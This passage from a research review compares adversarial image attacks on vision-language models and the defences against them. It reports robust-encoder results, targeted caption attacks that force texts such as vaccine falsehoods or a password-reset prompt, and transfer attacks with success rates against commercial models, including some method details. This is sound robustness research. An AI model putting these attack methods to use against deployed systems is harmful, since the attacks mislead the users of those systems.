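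Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Under attack, ΔLLaVA keeps 64% of its clean COCO score, while LLaVA with FARE keeps 28%. Adding adversarial instruction tuning helps question answering more than captioning. It raises the attacked VQAv2 score by 11.3 points and lowers the clean score by 5.3, whereas on COCO it raises the attacked score by only 4.9 and lowers the clean score by 11.5. At 4/255 it even lowers the attacked COCO score, from 100.1 to 95.4, so a developer who mainly needs captions might reasonably leave it out.

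ΔLLaVA also has a larger encoder and a higher resolution than the FARE model, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial pretraining. Malik and colleagues come closer to isolating it with AdvXLCLIP-L, another encoder trained on perturbed images and captions from the web, which is the same size as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA. They also raised FARE's resolution to match CLIP's. These are their clean scores and their scores under the staged attack at 8/255.

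| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO (CIDEr) | Flickr30k (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (%) | TextVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 121.3 / 1.6 | 79.4 / 0.5 | 75.5 / 0.0 | 42.9 / 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 77.3 / 11.3 | 31.3 / 3.2 | 57.9 / 13.2 | 9.8 / 1.2 |
| FARE | 108.7 / 17.9 | 66.4 / 8.2 | 67.1 / 19.1 | 31.0 / 5.7 |
| AdvXL-G (web data, then ImageNet) | 108.4 / 45.3 | 63.0 / 23.5 | 67.5 / 32.4 | 22.6 / 9.4 |
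| AdvXLCLIP-L (web data only) | 120.3 / 53.1 | 71.9 / 30.0 | 72.4 / 37.6 | 39.0 / 16.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 112.8 / 56.2 | 64.8 / 30.8 | 67.6 / 42.8 | 36.3 / 18.4 |

AdvXLCLIP-L scores about three times as high as FARE on COCO under attack, so the advantage of adversarial pretraining doesn't depend on a larger encoder. An extra round of adversarial training on ImageNet seems to hurt performance, because AdvXL-G, which had that round, scores lower than AdvXLCLIP-L on every dataset in the table, with or without an attack.

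Malik and colleagues conclude that the decisive factor is large-scale training on images with text, and that scale without text is not enough. Their results support only part of this, because the encoders they tested whose adversarial training involved no text, such as ViT-B/16, were trained only on ImageNet and so lacked scale as well. Testing whether scale alone is enough would require an encoder adversarially trained on billions of images without captions.

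The two teams agree that adversarial instruction tuning needs a robust encoder. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP, the model collapsed. Malik and colleagues found that doing so lowered LLaVA's average clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and its average VQA accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, while performance under attack stayed at zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues kept training the encoder during this stage, at a low learning rate, but Malik and colleagues left it unchanged because updating it reduced the average attacked caption score from 43.5 to 35.1 in their tests.

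### Targeted captions on defended models

A defended model that loses much of its CIDEr score may still resist an attacker who tries to make it output a particular sentence. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested this kind of attack on LLaVA, with and without a defence, using six target texts, such as false claims about vaccines and advice to sell stocks. They ran 5,000 rounds of APGD for each text on 10 COCO images, and people judged whether the target text had appeared. The table shows the success rates and the average CIDEr score of the captions at 8/255.

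| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | CIDEr at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.7 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 0% | 0% | 26.7% | 54.5 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 0% | 1.7% | 65.0% | 57.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA trained at 4/255 | 0% | 0% | 20.0% | 91.3 |
| Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 94.5 |

At 8/255, targeted attacks have a success rate of zero against both TeCoA and Δ²LLaVA, but the two models' captions differ greatly in quality. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that the success rate favours models that give irrelevant replies, since an irrelevant caption never contains the attacker's sentence. A targeted test therefore needs a caption score as well as the success rate.

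The 1.7% attack success rate against FARE at 8/255 is one success in 60 attempts. Malik and colleagues, by contrast, report that targeted attacks on FARE were largely successful at 8/255, although FARE had partly resisted them at 4/255. They used 25 COCO images and three target texts, and ran APGD for 10,000 rounds. Their own models, based on AdvXLCLIP-L, still suppressed the attacks.

The choice of target texts can explain only part of this disagreement. One of the three was "Please Reset Your Password", which the other team didn't use and which is probably easier to force because it is short. The other two, an insult and an instruction to visit a web link, resembled texts from the first experiment, where attacks using those texts succeeded against FARE in one of 20 attempts. Even if the password sentence had worked on every image, that would be only a third of all attempts. The doubled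 search length probably matters, since Schlarmann and Hein also found that longer searches succeed more often. FARE's higher resolution in the second experiment could matter too, because it gave the attacker more than twice as many pixels to change.

The low rate is therefore weak evidence that FARE is safe at 8/255.

The successful attacks at 16/255 may not all count as model failures. Wang, Xie and colleagues noticed that the perturbed images for Δ²LLaVA seemed to contain parts of the target text as visible writing. A model that repeats legible words has to some extent read the image correctly.

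### Encoder, resolution and prompt wording

The encoder has far more influence on these results than the language model. Malik and colleagues took images that they had computed on LLaVA with CLIP and gave them to LLaVA with FARE. The language model was the same, but at 8/255 the COCO score fell only from 117.9 to 114.1. Images computed on the FARE version itself lowered it to 19.1. (The clean score is higher than in the tables above because they trained the whole language model in this experiment.)

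Adding a robust encoder beside a weak one doesn't help much. LLaVA with AdvXL-G scored 75.6 on COCO after a single attack at 8/255, and LLaVA with CLIP scored 8.4. LLaVA with both encoders scored 10.9, because the attacker could exploit the weaker one. On clean images it scored 125.9, almost the same as CLIP's 126.5 and well above AdvXL-G's 110.4, so a clean test would not have revealed the vulnerability.

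Encoder size mattered less than the training method. Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-H, a larger version of AdvXLCLIP-L, scored 57.2 on COCO and 17.8% on TextVQA, compared with 53.1 and 16.4% for the smaller model.

Image resolution clearly affects clean scores, and a difference in resolution can hide the drop in clean score that a defence causes. In the main comparison in *Double Visual Defense*, ΔLLaVA scores 42.7% on clean TextVQA images and undefended LLaVA scores 37.0%, but ΔLLaVA uses 336-pixel images and that version of LLaVA uses 224-pixel ones. In a separate test with both at 336 pixels, the undefended model scored slightly higher, with 46.1% against 45.1%. The effect of resolution on robustness is harder to determine, because none of these experiments changed only the resolution.

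Changing the prompt is a defence that takes much less compute. Bhagwatkar and colleagues proposed it in 2024, in a study of design choices and prompt formats for vision-language models. According to Malik and colleagues, the study found that a different prompt could make undefended models more robust, but tested this only with the weaker single attack. Malik and colleagues repeated the test on captioning with the staged attack at 8/255, using four prompts. Two stated that the image might be, or certainly was, adversarially perturbed. The other two began with random characters or random sentences.

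Under the stronger attack, these prompts helped undefended LLaVA only marginally, and helped somewhat more when the model already had a robust encoder. This may be because a prompt can't restore information that the encoder has lost.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence can look strong merely because the attack was not designed for it. Images computed on LLaVA with CLIP, for example, would have made FARE appear almost immune. An adapted attack accounts for everything the defence does, so a claim of robustness applies only to attackers who know no more than the one in the test.

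The white-box protocol already includes the most important adaptation to adversarially trained encoders. The attack computes its gradients through that encoder, so each perturbation is made for the defended model. The tests of TeCoA, FARE, DAFT and Δ²LLaVA all do this.

A defence can still make gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust. One sign of this would be that images transferred from another model do more damage than the white-box attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for LLaVA with DAFT. At 4/255, the white-box attack lowered its average caption score to 32.7, while images computed on OpenFlamingo lowered it only to 65.4. Malik and colleagues also tried two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack on their best model and got results consistent with those from APGD.

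These checks make it unlikely that the large gains over undefended CLIP are illusory, but the attacked scores are only upper limits on robustness. On COCO at 8/255, FARE's score fell from 48.6 under a single attack to 17.9 under the staged one, and AdvXLCLIP-L's fell from 81.0 to 53.1. The gap between the two models stayed about the same, so their ranking is better supported than either score. There is less evidence on how DAFT handles targeted attacks, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested it only with untargeted ones.

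The claim for prompt changes is much weaker. Malik and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the modified prompt could compute images that get around it. Even when the attacker doesn't adapt to the new prompt, it gives an undefended model little protection.

Malik and colleagues added random noise to each image just before undefended LLaVA processed it. The adversarial perturbation depends on precise pixel values, so the noise disrupts it more than it disrupts the real content of the picture. With stronger noise, the cosine similarity between the vectors for an attacked image and its clean original rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Scores on attacked images rose from near zero to levels comparable with those of robust models, with little loss on clean images.

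They then adapted the attack by averaging the objective over several noisy copies of the image:

maximise (1/K) · [ L(x + δ + n₁) + … + L(x + δ + n_K) ],

where L measures how unlikely the correct caption or answer is, and n₁ to n_K are random noise patterns. This method, called expectation over transformation, looks for a perturbation that works whatever noise the defender happens to add. The defence still helped a great deal. But Malik and colleagues say that the improvement doesn't extend to a fully white-box attacker who adapts to the defence, and they describe noise only as a practical defence against attackers who don't know exactly what happens to the image. A noisy LLaVA and one with AdvXLCLIP-L can therefore have similar attacked scores without being equally robust, because the attacker in the AdvXLCLIP-L test had full access to the defended model.

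## Robustness of commercial models

The success rates in this section come from transfer attacks, so they give only an upper bound on robustness. This bound has changed considerably since 2025 because researchers have built stronger attacks and providers have replaced their models.

### The usual test

Most researchers follow much the same steps as Li and colleagues, who developed M-Attack:

1. Take source images from the 2017 competition dataset that the Bard study also used, resize them to 224 by 224 pixels, and pair each with a target image, usually a random COCO photograph.
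2. Perturb each source image towards its target on open encoders, normally at ε = 16/255 and for 300 rounds.
3. Send the result to the commercial model with the request "Describe this image", often with a limit of 20 or 25 words.
4. Have a judge model compare the reply with the same model's description of the target image.

The attack succeeds if the similarity score passes a cut-off. The cut-off was 0.3 in Li and colleagues' main results and is 0.5 in the main 2026 results below.

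### M-Attack in 2025

With 100 images, a budget of 16/255 and a cut-off of 0.3, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of the images against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5. Its success rates were similar on two models that were newer at the time, GPT-4.5 (95%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (37%). The attack from the Bard study, which Li and colleagues ran for comparison, succeeded on only 9% of the images against GPT-4o, 4% against Gemini 2.0 and 5% against Claude 3.5.

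Li and colleagues obtained the 29% rate for Claude 3.5 with a smaller step size, which they used because it generally worked better on that model. With the ordinary step size, the rate was 26%.

A targeted attack that fails can still make the model's description worse. Li and colleagues found that vague replies made up 6% to 21% of the failures of three older attacks on GPT-4o and 11% to 29% on Claude 3.5, but 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0. One of these attacks, AttackVLM, never got Gemini 2.0 to describe the target, but nearly half of the replies were vague. Gemini would look much less robust to these attacks if the measure required a correct description.

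### Three attacks from 2026

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRAF-Attack, which pulls the source image first towards a version of the target reduced to 56 by 56 pixels, then towards a 112-pixel version, and finally towards the full-size target. It also matches the outputs of some intermediate encoder layers, ignoring the 40% of patches that least resemble the target.

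FRA-Attack comes from Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They argue that the fine-grained part of the gradient mostly reflects quirks of the surrogates. Before each update, the software therefore splits the gradient into spatial frequencies and multiplies each one by

(1 − d)^1.5,

where d runs from 0 for the most gradual variation across the image to 1 for the most rapid.

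The third attack, IAU-FOA, appears in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). It groups each image's patch vectors into ten clusters and matches the clusters of the two images, giving less weight to those that have no good counterpart. It also computes every update on five copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact rendering.

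Every rate in the table is for 1,000 image pairs, a budget of 16/255 and a cut-off of 0.5. A dash means the researchers did not report that combination.

| Model | PRAF-Attack | FRA-Attack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 46.9% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 44.5% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 59.6% |
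| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3% | 67.4% (Flash) | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 50.8% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | – | 78.9% (Flash-Lite) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 81.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 72.9% (Sonnet), 76.8% (Opus) | 74.4% (Sonnet) |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 75.6% |

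Jia and colleagues tested the three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% across these five models, compared with 45.2% for MPCAttack and 41.7% for M-Attack-V2.

Many of these successes match the target's subject but little of its detail. At a cut-off of 0.8, PRAF-Attack's success rate falls to 17.7% on GPT-5.4 and 30.7% on Claude 4.7. At 0.9, it is 20.6% even on GPT-4o.

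An attacker could exceed any of these rates. In Nie and colleagues' own test, O-Attack scored ten points higher on GPT-5.4 than IAU-FOA did here.

### The same attack on older and newer models

M-Attack's success rate was 95% on GPT-4o in 2025, and Wang and colleagues measured 23.0% on GPT-5.4 in 2026 using a different cut-off, 0.5. With that cut-off, they found that M-Attack succeeded on 68.1% of the pairs against GPT-4o, so the change of model accounts for about 45 points of the 72-point drop.

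Li and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both report M-Attack at both cut-offs, on 1,000 pairs at 16/255. The table combines their results.

| Model | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 61.4% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 24.0% | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 23.4% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 | 76.3% | 44.4% | Li and colleagues |
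| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.6% | 42.9% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | 26.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 | 19.4% | 5.5% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 42.1% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5% | 49.2% | Yuan and colleagues |

OpenAI's models became harder to attack with M-Attack, while Anthropic's became much easier. Claude 3.5 was by far the most robust of the three 2025 models, but the two Claude 4.6 models are among the least robust of the 2026 ones. The image pairs and exact requests may have differed between the two tests, but such differences are unlikely to explain why the attack's success rate against Claude rose from 19% to 77%. The cause is unknown because the providers don't publish their vision encoders or how they prepare images.

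Comparisons within one paper are cleaner because the researchers used the same image pairs for both models. The next table gives these comparisons for M-Attack-V2, MPCAttack and the paper's own attack, again with 1,000 pairs, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and a cut-off of 0.5.

| Older and newer model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Paper's own attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5.4 | 83.9 → 36.9% | 87.9 → 38.3% | 92.5 → 60.8% | Wang and colleagues |
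| Gemini 2.5 → 3.1 | 63.0 → 43.8% | 72.9 → 62.5% | 81.3 → 70.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude 4.6 → 4.7 | 64.5 → 70.2% | 67.1 → 72.4% | 69.2 → 76.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 38.3 → 45.4% | 39.0 → 45.3% | 67.2 → 69.6% | Jia and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.4 → 32.3% | 45.3 → 31.5% | 69.6 → 61.4% | Jia and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash → 3.7 Flash | 52.5 → 55.3% | 67.3 → 71.3% | 77.6 → 81.2% | Jia and colleagues |
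| Claude Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | 72.3 → 66.9% | 72.4 → 68.3% | 82.2 → 75.6% | Jia and colleagues |

The newer model resisted all three attacks better in four of the seven comparisons and worse in the other three, so there is no steady trend towards robustness. Some of the differences are only two or three points and could be due to chance.

The rise from Claude 4.6 to 4.7 may partly reflect a difference in model size. Wang and colleagues' table lists the models only by version number, without specifying Opus or Sonnet. Yuan and colleagues found that all four of the stronger attacks they ran worked better on Opus 4.6 than on Sonnet 4.6, by 2 to 7 points.

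The largest gain in robustness, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, also varies most with the attack. M-Attack-V2's success rate fell by more than half, but PRAF-Attack's fell by only a third. In a separate run on 100 pairs, Wang and colleagues removed the part of PRAF-Attack that selects and matches intermediate layers. Its success rate fell from 69% to 36% on GPT-5.4, but only from 94% to 90% on LLaVA-1.6, an open model. So GPT-5.4 seems to resist attacks on the encoder's final output fairly well, and researchers who tried only such attacks would have overestimated its robustness.

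Zhao, Li and colleagues reported 60% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in the table. This is much higher than the 32.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that GPT-6 Astra is easier to attack.

### Reasoning models

In captioning, there is little sign that reasoning before answering helps a model notice that something is wrong with an image. In Li and colleagues' test, M-Attack succeeded on 94% of the images against o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and 95% against GPT-4o. The success rates were 35% for Claude 3.7 with extended thinking and 37% without it, and 81% for the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 and 78% for the ordinary version.

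Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 pairs and a cut-off of 0.5.

| Model | M-Attack, standard | M-Attack, thinking | FRA-Attack, standard | FRA-Attack, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 45.6% | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 26.8% | 50.8% | 51.0% |

They also ran two other attacks, and in all twelve comparisons the thinking and non-thinking versions differed by less than four points, with neither consistently better.

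Both teams give much the same explanation, which is that the perturbation affects the model's vision and the reasoning happens afterwards, in text.

Describing an image in a sentence also requires little reasoning. McDonald, Lei and colleagues did report a somewhat lower attack success rate with more reasoning, but for classification. Reasoning might help more with questions that require comparing several parts of an image, but these tests contain none.

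### Smaller budgets

All the success rates so far are for a budget of 16/255, at which people can sometimes see the noise. The next table shows how much the success rate varies with the budget, with 100 image pairs in every case.

| Attack and victim | Cut-off | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | 0.3 | 26% | 82% | 95% | – |
| M-Attack, Gemini 2.0 | 0.3 | 11% | 46% | 78% | – |
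| M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | 0.3 | 1% | 5% | 29% | – |
| FRA-Attack, average of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5 | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

Halving the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered M-Attack's success rate by only 13 points on GPT-4o, but eliminated most of its successes on Claude 3.5. A ranking of attacks or models at one budget is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gaps between them at another.

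Longer searches barely make up for a limited perturbation budget. FRA-Attack's average at 16/255 rose from 29.0% after 50 rounds to 60.0% after 300, but only to 62.3% after 500. A better attack can help more, as O-Attack did on GPT-5.4 at 8/255.

### Sampling error

A success rate from a limited set of images is an estimate of the rate over all similar images. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. For a measured rate p on n images, its 95% limits are

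( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

In the Bard study, 22 of 100 attacks succeeded, which gives an interval from about 15% to 31%. A model with a true rate of 30% could have produced the same result. If 220 of 1,000 attacks had succeeded, the interval would be about 19.5% to 24.7%. PRAF-Attack's 60.8% success rate on GPT-5.4 comes from 1,000 pairs, so its interval is about 58% to 64%.

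M-Attack had a success rate of 95% on GPT-4o, with a confidence interval of about 89% to 98%. When Li and colleagues increased the test set to 1,000 images, the rate was 86.8%, just below that interval.

Jia and colleagues give a clearer example. They tested three attacks on the same six commercial models, using 100 pairs for their defence tests and 1,000 for the main comparison. The average success rates follow.

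| Attack | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | 63.8% | 53.7% |
| MPCAttack | 69.0% | 58.9% |
| IAU-FOA | 85.5% | 75.0% |

IAU-FOA probably scored higher on the small set because those 100 pairs were easier, not because the researchers used them to choose its settings. The two older attacks also scored ten points higher there. The average over six models isn't equivalent to 600 independent trials, because it rests on the same 100 pairs of pictures, and an easy pair tends to be easy for every model.

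The gaps between the attacks hardly changed from the small set to the large one. IAU-FOA led MPCAttack by 16.5 points on the first and 16.1 on the second. When every attack is tested on the same pairs, the differences between their rates are more reliable than the rates themselves.

### What the tests leave out

These four papers test models on describing images, so they provide little evidence about visual question answering. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for VQA or multi-turn conversations. Cao and colleagues did get commercial models to give some false answers, but they used only 100 images and an older attack.

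The pictures also vary little. Nearly all are photographs, and Yuan and colleagues say that FRA-Attack isn't designed for line drawings or screenshots full of text, which people often upload to chatbots.

The source images are only 224 pixels wide. The measured rates already reflect any processing the service applies to images of that size, but a service may shrink a large photograph before the model receives it, which could destroy part of the perturbation. Jia and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this in their defence tests, where they altered the images before sending them to the six commercial models.

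| Processing before upload | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Colour depth reduced to 4 bits | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a learned purification method | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

Ordinary JPEG compression weakens the attacks only slightly. The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, weakens them much more. Shrinking a picture also blends neighbouring pixels, so resizing may protect users to some extent, but none of these tests measures this effect.

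Unannounced model updates are another problem. Three teams report success rates for M-Attack on GPT-4o ranging from 57.6% to 68.1% at a cut-off of 0.5. An update could explain some of this difference, but so could different image pairs, requests or judges.

Researchers usually test their own attacks and choose the settings of the competing ones. For instance, Yuan and colleagues switched off a feature of M-Attack-V2 that finds extra images similar to the target, so that every attack would use a single target image.

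This seems to have done little harm, at least for the older attacks. Three teams ran M-Attack on GPT-5.4 with 1,000 pairs and got 21.9%, 23.0% and 23.4%. For M-Attack-V2 they got 36.9%, 37.9% and 38.3%, although one test had the feature switched off and another used a larger set of surrogates.

These papers do not compare PRAF-Attack, FRA-Attack and IAU-FOA directly, so the best available comparison is each attack's lead over M-Attack-V2 in its own paper. On GPT-5.4, the leads are 24 points for PRAF-Attack, 7 for FRA-Attack and 29 for IAU-FOA. On Claude 4.6, they are 5 for PRAF-Attack, 10 for FRA-Attack and 11 for IAU-FOA, with the latter two tested on Sonnet. Whether PRAF-Attack or FRA-Attack has the larger lead therefore depends on the model.
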